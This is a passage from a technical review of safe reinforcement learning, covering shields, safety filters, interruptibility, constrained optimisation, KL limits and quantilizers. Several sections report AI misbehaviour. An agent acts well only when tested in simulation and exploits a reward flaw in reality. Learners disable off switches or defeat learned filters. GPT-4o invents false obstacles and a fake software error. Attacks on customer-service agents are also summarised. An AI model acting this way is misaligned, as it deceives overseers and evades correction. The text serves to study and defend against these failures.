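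The researchers tested the guard with five Qwen models on 278 customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. Without the guard, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed a record, in 28 of 1,390 runs. The true number may be higher, because the researchers could not check afterwards whether customers had consented. With the guard, the agents carried out none, as must be the case if the guard works as proved. The guard stopped 1,702 calls in two sets of runs, but about a third of these were invalid, and invalid calls had no effect in the unguarded runs either.

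The share of tasks completed fell from 72.7 to 68.9 per cent when the guard only refused calls, and to 70.9 per cent when it also explained which rule the call had broken. The drop to 70.9 per cent is small enough to be due to chance. But in retail alone, the guard with explanations lowered the share from 73.9 to 66.0 per cent.

The guard reduced success on legitimate tasks much more in a second benchmark, DTap, which tests whether attackers can misuse an agent. In this test, the guard let agents read records but not change them. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.9 per cent of cases instead of 57.9, but the success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. Telecoms was the only area where the guard kept nearly all attackers out without reducing success on legitimate tasks, because those tasks rarely require changes. Sankar and colleagues point out that a guard that allowed legitimate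 changes could not offer as much protection as these attack figures suggest.

### What must be right for the guarantee to hold

A shield enforces only the property that its designers wrote down. On DTap, 289 attacks succeeded despite a guard whose rules covered only tool calls. The guard worked as specified and allowed no state-changing calls in those attacks. The harm came from what the agent wrote, such as a false bill amount or a request for card details under a pretext.

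The abstraction must include everything the environment can do. If people could draw 1.5 litres per second from the tank, closing the valve at 4 litres could empty it within three seconds, and the shield would still permit closing it. The shield also offers no protection once the environment visibly departs from the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues count that departure as a win for the controller, since the shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction, so every later action counts as safe. A learner that gets more reward from the unmodelled behaviour may steer towards it, just as a policy can exploit an error in a world model.

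Finally, the shield must receive a correct description of the current state. If the tank's gauge reads one litre too high, the shield will allow the valve to close when the gauge reads 4 litres but the tank holds only 3. For language-model agents, this description often depends on another model. In one of the areas they tested, Anand and colleagues tried replacing GPT-4.1 as the labeller with five smaller or open models that they had not trained for the job. The share of tasks that a shielded Qwen3 agent got right on all three attempts fell from 80 per cent to between 2 and 7 per cent. Without a shield, the same agent got at least a third of the tasks right on all five attempts.

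Sankar and colleagues' guard deals with part of this problem by ignoring any claim of approval in a tool's output. It accepts only a confirmation tied to the exact action, and each confirmation can be used only once. But their proofs don't cover the step that turns a customer's conversation into a record of consent. In the experiments, a language model performed that step, and some of the confirmations it produced were wrong.

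## How learners respond when their actions are blocked

A correct shield limits what a learner can do, but the learner can still learn to choose actions that the shield blocks. Some learners keep choosing a blocked action indefinitely, some learn to work within the block, and some find a way around it. Which of these happens depends largely on the learning algorithm, which designers often choose for reasons unrelated to safety.

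### Chosen and executed actions

Langlois and Everitt describe blocked learners with a modified-action Markov decision process. It adds a function P_A(a | π, s) to the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of an ordinary MDP. This function gives the probability that the learner ends up taking action a in state s when its policy is π.

Here π is the learned policy, and the probabilities P_A make up the executed policy. A simple shield, for example, sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scales up the others until they sum to 1.

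P_A can depend on the whole policy, not just the action chosen at the moment, so it can represent a supervisor who tests the learner elsewhere before letting it act, or one who inspects its network. It also covers accidental changes, such as a worn motor that no longer follows commands.

If a block costs the learner reward, a learning algorithm may favour either of two responses:

- Steering towards states with less supervision, for example by hiding or by disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial state incentive.
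- Shaping the policy itself to avoid correction, which they call an adversarial policy incentive. Despite the name, this includes simply choosing a permitted action, as well as looking harmless to an overseer.

### How the update rule decides the outcome

Three of the algorithms that Langlois and Everitt compare keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each action in each state. After each step they adjust one entry:

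Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γN − Q(s, a)]

Here a is the executed action, r is the reward, α sets the size of the adjustment, and N is the estimated value of the next state, s′. The algorithms differ only in N:

- Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state, max Q(s′, a′), whether or not a block would allow that action.
- Virtual Sarsa uses Q(s′, a′) for an action a′ drawn from the learned policy, even if a block would change it.
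- Empirical Sarsa uses Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the learner actually takes next.

A fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, keeps no such table. It tries many slightly different policies and moves towards those with the highest total reward.

Suppose the hospital robot starts at a junction one step before the patient's door. It can go to the door or take a separate passage, which is worth 10 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 4.8 because the robot would deliver the parcel on the eighth step. At the door, the shortcut through the room is worth 8.1 and the corridor 5.9. The robot learned these values before engineers installed an interlock that changes "enter" to "wait".

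With Q-learning, going to the door appears to be worth 0.9 × 8.1 ≈ 7.3, so the robot goes there and gets stuck, as in the earlier example. Virtual Sarsa produces the same behaviour because its learned policy at the door is also "enter".

With empirical Sarsa, the action after the robot reaches the door is "wait". Leaving aside random exploration, waiting leads only to more waiting, so the values of waiting and of going to the door both fall to 0. The robot therefore takes the passage and earns 4.8. But its estimate for "enter" is still 8.1, so it would choose "enter" again if someone placed it at the door. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future blocks but not for a block on the current action.

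The evolution strategy compares whole runs. The best available run goes to the door and then along the corridor, and is worth 10 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 5.3.

Langlois and Everitt prove that virtual Sarsa, like Q-learning, converges to the values it would have if no actions were blocked, so neither has either adversarial incentive. Empirical Sarsa has only the state incentive, and direct reward maximisation has both.

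The convergence proofs assume that the learner takes every action in every state infinitely often. A permanent interlock prevents this. If engineers had installed it before training, the robot's estimate for "enter" would have stayed at its starting value. Empirical Sarsa also needs a stable solution, which does not always exist. In one counterexample, a supervisor replaces an action only if the policy chooses it with certainty. The action looks best until the learner chooses it with certainty, and then it looks bad, so no policy is stable.

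### A supervisor that tests the agent in simulation

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in a small environment called Simulation-Oversight. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10 per cent of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. It then either completes the task honestly or exploits a flaw in the reward. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3 respectively.

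Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real agent to abort, which gives the agent a reward of −3. The researchers trained each algorithm in 100 runs of 10 million steps, and each algorithm reached the same policy in all of its runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the environment.

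| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| Intended behaviour | Reality | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

Because of how the programs broke ties, the first three algorithms started with the intended behaviour, and training made them worse. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to attempt the exploit every time, and the supervisor always caught them. Empirical Sarsa learned that reality leads to an abort and switched to simulation, where nobody intervenes.

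The evolution strategy learned to behave well in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. It loses little reward by behaving well in simulation, since it ends up there only one time in ten. It needed far more training data than the others. Nothing in its design refers to supervisors or deception, and it found this policy because the policy yields the most reward.

Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably the most desirable of the four, even though they earn the least reward. The two algorithms' repeated attempts show the supervisor that the reward has a flaw, whereas the evolution strategy's policy hides it.

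### Off switches and whisky

Ignoring changes to an agent's actions is sometimes undesirable. Langlois and Everitt also used two grid puzzles from earlier work. In the first, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables its off switch. In the second, a bottle of whisky lies on the shortest path. Drinking it earns a small reward, but the environment then replaces 90 per cent of the agent's actions with random ones, which mostly lead away from the goal.

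In both the off-switch and whisky puzzles, something changes the agent's actions. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa don't take such changes into account, and they left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy do, and they avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch.

Designers can get both right if they decide which changes to its actions the learner should treat as part of the environment. Q-learning ignores the whisky's effects because it records the action the agent actually took. If it recorded the action the agent chose, those effects would look like part of the environment, and Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky. This requires the change to depend only on the policy's choice in the current state, which rules out supervisors like the one in Simulation-Oversight.

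The choice of which action to record also matters for the hospital robot. If Q-learning recorded "enter" each time the interlock made the robot wait, the estimate for "enter" would fall to 0.9 × 5.9 ≈ 5.3. The corridor's estimate of 5.9 would then be higher, so the robot would take the corridor even if the interlock later failed.

These results may not hold for policy-gradient methods, which developers use most often for reinforcement learning on language models. Langlois and Everitt tested one, REINFORCE, in a one-step task where the environment favoured whichever actions the policy made unlikely. It behaved differently from all four other algorithms and received even less reward than Q-learning. They left a precise explanation to future work.

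### Safe interruptibility

The off-switch puzzle belongs to a line of work that began with studies of human interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or carry boxes in from outside, which is more valuable. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of its task, it learns to prefer sorting, although nobody wanted to change its priorities.

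Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Such an agent has no reason to prevent or seek interruptions.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa, which matches empirical Sarsa above, is not. Its counterexample for Sarsa uses a discount factor of 0.5 and gives the agent two options. The first earns 1 per step but passes through a state where a person may interrupt the agent and cancel that step's reward. The second earns 0.9 per step and never enters that state. Without interruptions, the first option is worth 2 and the second 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the first is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that learns from its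 interrupted behaviour will switch to the second option, where it can't be interrupted.

The remedy is a version of Sarsa that updates its estimates using an action drawn from its own policy instead of the action the interruption imposed. The same change turns empirical Sarsa into virtual Sarsa. Orseau and Armstrong also consider an idealised agent that learns to act well in any computable deterministic environment, and show how to make it safely interruptible in a weaker, average sense.

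The guarantee requires the agent to keep exploring, so the button can't work every time. Under one schedule, the probability that a press takes effect is 1 − c/log t after t steps, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, about 7 per cent of presses would fail after a million steps and 5 per cent after a billion. A smaller constant makes failures rarer, but also gives the agent less experience of the situations that interruptions keep it from reaching.

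Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly over policies could be safely interruptible. The evolution strategy's behaviour in the off-switch puzzle suggests that such methods need some modification to be safely interruptible.

### Dependence on the shield

Much recent robotics research aims to have the learner adapt to having its actions blocked. The blocking is done by safety filters, which do the same job as shields, usually for machines with continuous movements. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the filter as part of the environment. It proves that if the filter changes no more actions than safety requires, the best policy in the filtered environment, run through the same filter, earns as much reward as the best policy that is safe without the filter. This result is a counterpart of the convergence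 result for shields.

The theorem concerns the policy and the filter together, and the learned policy may be unsafe without the filter. If the interlock replaced "enter" with "take the corridor" instead of "wait", choosing either "enter" or "take the corridor" would lead to the same place and earn the same reward, so training would give the robot no reason to stop choosing "enter".

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this dependence on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight. They trained it behind a filter and subtracted a penalty that grew with the size of each correction. They then tested it with and without the filter, on a scale where a perfect flight scores 250:

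| Penalty weight | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty, the drone learned to rely on the filter and could barely fly the course without it. With a large penalty, it learned to fly with few corrections and could perform without the filter. But every controller, including those trained with large penalties, broke the safety limits once the researchers removed the filter.

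*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reports that penalizing the learner each time the safety filter intervened improved training on a pendulum and a small drone. But such a penalty rewards the learner for avoiding correction by any means. If the filter relies on an accurate model, the learner can avoid correction only by choosing safe actions, but if the filter is a learned model, the learner can also look for unsafe actions that the filter misjudges. William Saunders and colleagues found in 2018 that agents learned to defeat the learned filters supervising them.

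Many designers accept that the policy will depend on its filter. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained four-legged robots to play a touchdown game behind a filter that prevents falls, collisions and leaving the field. Their method beat eight other safe-learning methods in simulation, and they keep the filter on when the robots play. *FAITH* (2026) also puts no safety term in the task reward and evaluates the policy and the filter as a unit. Accepting this dependence is reasonable for a robot that never operates without its filter, but riskier for a model that other people can copy, retrain or connect to new tools.

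Designers have to choose between a learner that ignores blocks and one that adapts to them. A learner that ignores blocks keeps the unwanted policy, so it needs the shield for as long as it operates, but its blocked attempts leave a record that people can study. A learner that adapts may give up the unwanted action, but it may also find a route that the shield doesn't cover, and then there will be no blocked attempts to show people the problem.

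### When the rules leave no honest answer

A trained language model can also respond to a block within a single conversation, without further training. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (June 2026), by Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo of the bank J.P. Morgan, describes how GPT-4o, released in 2024, behaved when it could not obey all of its rules. The paper opens with an incident from an early test of a banking agent. A user told the agent that its connection would die unless it handed over billing information. The agent replied three times with an invented software error, then carried on normally when the user offered a one-time password.

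In the controlled experiments, a state machine blocked whatever the customer wanted, such as an account balance. A second language model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers then closed the agent's honest ways out one after another and counted the turns in which it invented an obstacle:

- With honest exits open, it invented none in 360 turns, even when its instructions threatened it with replacement or hinted at making excuses.
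- After the researchers removed the account data and stopped the agent from stepping out of its role, it invented obstacles in 14 of 240 turns. In a similar session it blamed a slow hand-off between two computer systems, although its instructions mentioned only a loading screen.
- When they closed every honest exit, including taking back an earlier claim, it did so in 71 of 240 turns.

Not all of the agent's honest responses were harmless. In the first 360 turns, it revealed data from its instructions 62 times and stepped out of its role 26 times. A bank has good reasons to forbid both, but each rule leaves the agent with fewer truthful responses.

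The evidence is limited to one older model, and each set of 240 turns comes from only four conversations. Two of the eight conversations contained no invented obstacles. When every exit was closed, the instructions also included examples of excuses and fragments of error codes, so in some of the 71 cases the model may only have been following a suggestion. The 14 cases are better evidence because their instructions had no such examples, though they built on earlier instructions that permitted plausible explanations. The line between an excuse and a fabrication is also unclear. At one intermediate level the researchers counted no fabrications, yet they report that the agent cited audit restrictions that were not in its instructions.

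Rodríguez and colleagues also tested whether the agent would use the correct balance if they supplied it. When they did so at turn 5, before the agent had invented anything, it gave the customer the figures. When they did so at turn 15, after three turns with fabrications, it ignored the balance and kept inventing information. They ran each test only once, so the pattern may not replicate.

Of the five roles tested in the bank, only the compliance officer did not fabricate when the researchers removed the data. Its formal manner allowed it to say, truthfully, that it was not authorised to comment. When the researchers removed every way to avoid answering, it fabricated too.

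A restriction on an agent that talks to people has to leave it something honest to say. A shield on tool calls doesn't ensure this, because it can guarantee that a permitted call always exists without controlling how the agent explains a refusal. Designers can explicitly permit a truthful refusal and a transfer to a person, and check that no other rule forbids them. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a program that checks before each reply whether the agent can obey all its current rules and calls in a person if it can't. They also warn that attackers could use detailed refusals to work out the rules, but an agent can honestly say that it can't help and leave out the reason.

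## Limiting cost and distance from a trusted policy during training

A shield checks actions one at a time. Designers can instead change the training problem so that the learner looks for the best policy within a limit. The limit can apply to expected costs, such as the number of collisions in a run, or to the distance from a trusted policy, such as one that imitates people. Developers of language models routinely limit distance, and some also limit cost.

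### Constrained decision problems

A constrained MDP adds one or more costs to an ordinary MDP. The environment returns a cost at each step, just as it returns a reward, and the designers set a limit d on the expected total. The learner's problem is then to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r is the expected return and J_c the expected total cost.

Suppose a task has one state and lasts one step. A risky action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, a safe action has a reward and a cost of 0, and the limit on expected cost is 0.1. A policy that takes the risky action with probability p has an expected return of p and an expected cost of p, so the best permitted policy takes it 10 per cent of the time. This policy has to randomise, which is never necessary for an optimal policy in an ordinary MDP.

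No fixed penalty makes this policy the only optimal one. If the designers subtract λ from the reward for each unit of cost, the risky action is worth 1 − λ. The learner then does best to take the risk every time if λ is below 1, and never if λ is above 1. If λ is exactly 1, all policies tie, so taking the risk with a probability of 10 per cent is no better than any other policy.

The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty during training. It looks for

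max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ[J_c(π) − d].

In practice, λ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Suppose the learner in the example always switches to the best policy for the current λ. When it takes the risk, its cost is 0.9 above the limit, and when it doesn't, its cost is 0.1 below. One risky update raises λ as much as nine safe updates lower it, so the learner takes the risk a tenth of the time over training. But at any moment, its policy is either to always take the risk or to never take it. Real learners change more gradually, but their policies can still oscillate, so the final policy depends on when the designers stop training.

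### A limit in place of a penalty

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) argue that designers should state safety requirements as limits, separately from the reward. A designer who uses a penalty has to guess how much harm a success is worth, and can check the guess only by training. If the penalty is too small, the learner behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the learner may learn nothing. A limit expresses the requirement directly and provides a natural stopping point, because making the learner safer beyond some level brings little benefit.

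Critics, including Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) in *Correlated Proxies*, say that this only moves the alignment problem, because a mistake in the costs can make an agent unsafe just as a mistake in the reward can. Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn costs from human feedback, as they already do with rewards. They also conjecture that costs will carry over between tasks better than rewards do. For example, a reward for assembling one product may be useless for another, but a cost for hitting a person applies whatever the robot is building.

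With a cost limit, the hospital robot's designers wouldn't have to decide how many deliveries a disturbed night is worth. But if they forgot the sleeping patient when writing the reward, they could just as easily do so when writing the costs.

Ray and colleagues tested several algorithms in 18 simulated environments, where robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without touching hazards. Each unsafe step had a cost of 1. Adding a Lagrangian penalty to PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs, cut the cost in excess of the limit by 97 per cent, but the return was only 24 per cent as high. Some of the lost return may have been obtainable only by crossing hazards. Over all of training, the constrained robots still incurred about a quarter of the unconstrained robots' costs. Another algorithm, which calculates the penalty from scratch at every update, kept 78 per cent of the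 return but removed only 41 per cent of the excess cost.

In language models, designers have also used the Lagrangian method to limit the proxy reward itself, because they suspect that very high scores are a sign of hacking. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared this method with others in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca on scores from proxy reward models with 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters, and used an 8-billion-parameter "gold" model to supply the true reward. The limit kept the proxy reward near its threshold, but the true reward kept changing and training was unstable.

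### Rare disasters within an average limit

A limit on expected cost applies to the average over all runs, so a single run can exceed it. Suppose one run in 10,000 ends in a disaster with a cost of 1,000 and the others have no cost. The expected cost is 0.1, so this policy would meet the limit in the one-state example. If the designers gave every unsafe event a cost of 1, however serious, the same limit would allow a disaster in one run in ten.

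Ray and colleagues mention other kinds of limit. A chance constraint limits the probability that a run's total cost reaches some level. A rule that at most one run in 100,000 may cost 100 or more would exclude the policy with the rare disaster, although it would treat a cost of 100 and a cost of a million alike. A limit on conditional value at risk caps the average cost of the worst runs. In the example, the worst 1 per cent of runs cost 10 on average, so limiting that average to 1 would also exclude the policy.

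These limits still require the learner to estimate how often disasters happen. In 1,000 runs, the example policy has about a 90 per cent chance of causing no disaster, in which case the learner would have no cost to react to.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

To train a language model from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model to people's judgements of its responses. They then train the language model to score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

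KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log [π(x)/π₀(x)]

Here π₀ is the trusted policy and the sum runs over all responses x. The unit is the nat if the logarithms are natural. The divergence measures how much evidence one response from π gives, on average, that it came from π rather than π₀.

Training maximises the expected reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

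π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Each response's probability under the trusted policy is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. The constant Z makes the resulting probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the trusted policy gives a frank answer 99 per cent of the time and a flattering one 1 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores the frank answer 1 and the flattering one 2. With β = 1, the optimal policy flatters 2.7 per cent of the time. With β = 0.2 it flatters 60 per cent of the time, and with β = 0.1 more than 99 per cent. But an answer the trusted policy would never give still has zero probability under the optimal policy, for any β.

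*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this solution as a Bayesian update, which multiplies prior probabilities by the likelihood of the evidence. The trusted policy corresponds to the prior, exp(r(x)/β) to the likelihood, and π* to the updated beliefs. The paper shows that maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the divergence from π*. This explains why such training can preserve varied answers, whereas a learner that only maximises reward should always give the single highest-scoring answer.

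Alignment researchers disagree about whether closeness to the trusted policy is valuable in itself. Some see it as a stopgap until designers can include everything they want, such as variety, in the reward. Others doubt that feedback on complex tasks will ever be reliable enough, so they want models to stay close to human data.

Designers can combine this penalty with a limit on cost. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score safety, and balances the two scores with a Lagrangian penalty. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) proves that developers can solve the same problem in two stages. They first train for helpfulness, then treat the result as the new trusted policy and train for safety. The exponential factors multiply, so the order doesn't affect the optimum. In the paper's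 experiments with Alpaca, the two-stage method beat Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

The distance penalty also removes the tie in the one-state example. If the trusted policy takes the risk half the time and β = 0.1, a fixed λ of about 1.22 makes taking it 10 per cent of the time uniquely optimal. But the designers would have to know the rewards and the trusted policy to calculate that λ in advance. The limit in the combined problem is still an average over prompts and answers, so it still permits rare disasters.

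### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a learner that cannot make any action much more likely than the trusted policy does. It ranks the trusted policy's actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the top few per cent (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). If the share is 100 per cent, the quantilizer imitates the trusted policy. As the share shrinks, it gets closer to always taking the best action the trusted policy might ever take.

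Suppose the trusted policy causes a disaster with probability one in a million, and the quantilizer samples from the top 1 per cent:

1. The actions in the top 1 per cent have a total probability of 0.01 under the trusted policy.
2. The quantilizer chooses only among these, in the same proportions, so it multiplies each of their probabilities by 100 and reduces all others to zero.
3. In the worst case, every disastrous action is in the top 1 per cent, and the probability of disaster rises to 100 in a million, or one in 10,000.

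By the same argument, the expected harm of any kind is at most 100 times its level under the trusted policy. The designers don't have to know which actions are harmful or how bad they are. Taylor also shows that no other rule with this guarantee achieves higher expected utility. A rule that took some action more than 100 times as often as the trusted policy would break the guarantee for any harm that only that action causes.

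A KL limit gives no such guarantee for individual actions. The quantilizer in the example has a divergence of log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats from the trusted policy. A learner allowed the same divergence could use all of it to raise the probability of the disaster from one in a million to 38 per cent.

The quantilizer's guarantee depends on how safe the trusted policy is. If people cause a disaster in one of every 1,000 decisions, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1 per cent of their actions could cause one in every ten. MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly when they make repeated decisions, and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

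Repeated sampling weakens the guarantee because the factors multiply. A quantilizer that samples separately from the top 1 per cent at each of three decisions can make a particular sequence a million times as likely. If it samples once from the top 1 per cent of complete sequences, the factor is only 100, but it has to generate and compare whole plans.

Limiting each decision may not be enough, because a sequence of decisions can do more harm than the sum of the harms from each one. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and the trusted policy does each half the time. Neither choice can become more than twice as likely as under the trusted policy, and neither is harmful by itself. But if another computer stores the choices as ones and zeros and eventually runs them as code, some sequence of trades would amount to a dangerous program.

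*Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises the more general objection that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful. Quantilizing also takes a lot of computation, since finding an answer in the top 1 per cent requires on the order of 100 samples. *When to use quantilization* concludes that the method is worthwhile if some fairly common actions are much better than average, and that otherwise plain imitation is best in the cases it considers realistic.

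### When the reward has rare, very large errors

A learner with a KL limit can exploit a reward model that occasionally gives a worthless answer an enormous score. A reward has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, with such a reward, some policies have an arbitrarily high expected reward and an arbitrarily small divergence from the trusted policy.

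Suppose the trusted policy gets a reward above t with probability 1/t², so the probability of a reward above 1,000 is one in a million. A learner that raises this to 1 per cent gains at least 10 in expected reward and diverges from the trusted policy by about 0.08 nats. If it instead raises the probability of a reward above a million to one in 100,000, it still gains at least 10 but diverges by only about 0.00015 nats. If the tail were exponential, with probability e⁻ᵗ of a reward above t, getting a reward above 1,000 in 1 per cent of cases would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

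Suppose the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward, and the true value of the answers has a light tail. A policy this close to the trusted policy can't have a noticeably higher true value, because that would require a larger divergence. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true value stays where it began. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

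If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper bound, weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit. The same contrast appears, under somewhat stronger assumptions, for a learner that picks at random among all options with proxy reward above a threshold. That learner closely resembles a quantilizer, so a quantilizer's selectivity can also yield no gain in true value, even though its bound on harm still holds.

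Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text fragments with each reward model, and 16,000 sequences from a chat model with the larger reward model. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, although the larger reward model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also used a search algorithm to find high-scoring sequences. A policy that produced the best of these 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in expected reward.

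These reward models therefore don't seem to have the flaw, and designers can rule it out by capping the reward. The proofs also show only that bad low-divergence policies exist, not that training would find them. But the reassuring result requires errors to be independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training from human feedback has worked.

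### When the trusted policy is only a prediction

Designers rarely have the trusted policy itself, so they limit the learner's distance from a model that predicts what trusted people would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Cohen and colleagues, argues that this limit can fail to keep the learner close to the trusted policy. Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but the predictive model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A learner that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person.

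A good predictor has to assign some probability to actions that people would never take, because it can't rule them out in situations it hasn't seen. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the person it imitates behaves and gives simpler ones more weight. Some of these hypotheses have the form "act as usual until event E, then do whatever gives the most reward". If E has never happened, such a hypothesis fits the data exactly as well as "act as usual".

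If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary one. When E happens, the learner can follow this hypothesis from then on, using about 14 nats in total. More training data barely raises this figure, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring. Developers of self-driving cars, for example, still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

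Current models are too weak to show this failure in full, but Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and a learner played the teacher. The learner earned more reward the more positive a separate model rated the student's replies. It had a fixed budget for KL divergence from the original Mixtral over the whole conversation.

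With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and silence left room for more turns. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because the original model also predicts more silence once a transcript contains several silent turns. With 10 nats, the teacher moved towards the same behaviour but couldn't always get the student to stay silent. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the original model above the 10-nat teacher in 85 per cent of cases and above the 20-nat teacher in 89 per cent.

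A divergence of 10 nats can make a behaviour about 22,000 times as likely. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, so the learner had probably moved much further from real teachers than from Mixtral. They also found that, with the same total budget, longer conversations had at least as large a share of silences. A small divergence per word is therefore little reassurance in a long conversation. The theory also requires reward-maximising plans in general to be simple enough to exploit in this way, which the experiment doesn't show.

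The proposed repair is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis about the person it imitates gives it. If three plausible hypotheses give an action probabilities of 5, 2 and 0 per cent, the imitator uses 0. The probabilities may then add up to less than 1, and the system asks the person for help with the remaining probability. If one of the plausible hypotheses describes the person correctly, any policy within a given KL divergence of the pessimistic imitator is also within that divergence of the person's policy.

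The need for help declines over time, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it. They are reluctant to rely on such a group where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

### Limiting visit counts instead of action probabilities

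Small changes to individual actions can add up to a large change in the states a policy reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the trusted policy in its action probabilities, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore limit the difference between the two policies' visit counts, which grows as glucose drifts.

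Their approach starts from a weaker requirement than unhackability, which is that the proxy correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that the trusted policy visits. A policy trained on the proxy counts as hacking if its true return is lower than the trusted policy's. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed correlates with short journeys as long as cars drive as people do. But when Laidlaw and colleagues trained self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway sped up while other drivers waited indefinitely.

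They prove a lower bound on the improvement in true return:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Each gain is measured relative to the trusted policy, in units of that reward's standard deviation under the trusted policy. The correlation is r, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' visit counts, with each policy's counts scaled to sum to 1. If r = 0.8 and both the proxy gain and χ² are 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the policy has to move further for the same proxy gain, so that χ² is 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer guarantees improvement. The bound also requires that the new policy go only where the trusted policy sometimes goes.

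Chi-squared divergence penalises large departures much more heavily than KL divergence. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1 per cent has a chi-squared divergence of 99. A learner limited to the same chi-squared divergence could raise the probability of a disaster from one in a million to about 1 per cent. Under the equivalent KL limit, it could raise it to 38 per cent, while the quantilizer could raise it only to 0.01 per cent.

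Visit counts are hard to calculate directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the learner's states and actions from the trusted policy's, and used its output to estimate the divergence. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher numbers are better.

| Environment | Trusted policy | Proxy, no limit | Action limit (KL) | Visit-count limit (χ²) | Trained on true reward |
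|---|---|---|---|---|---|
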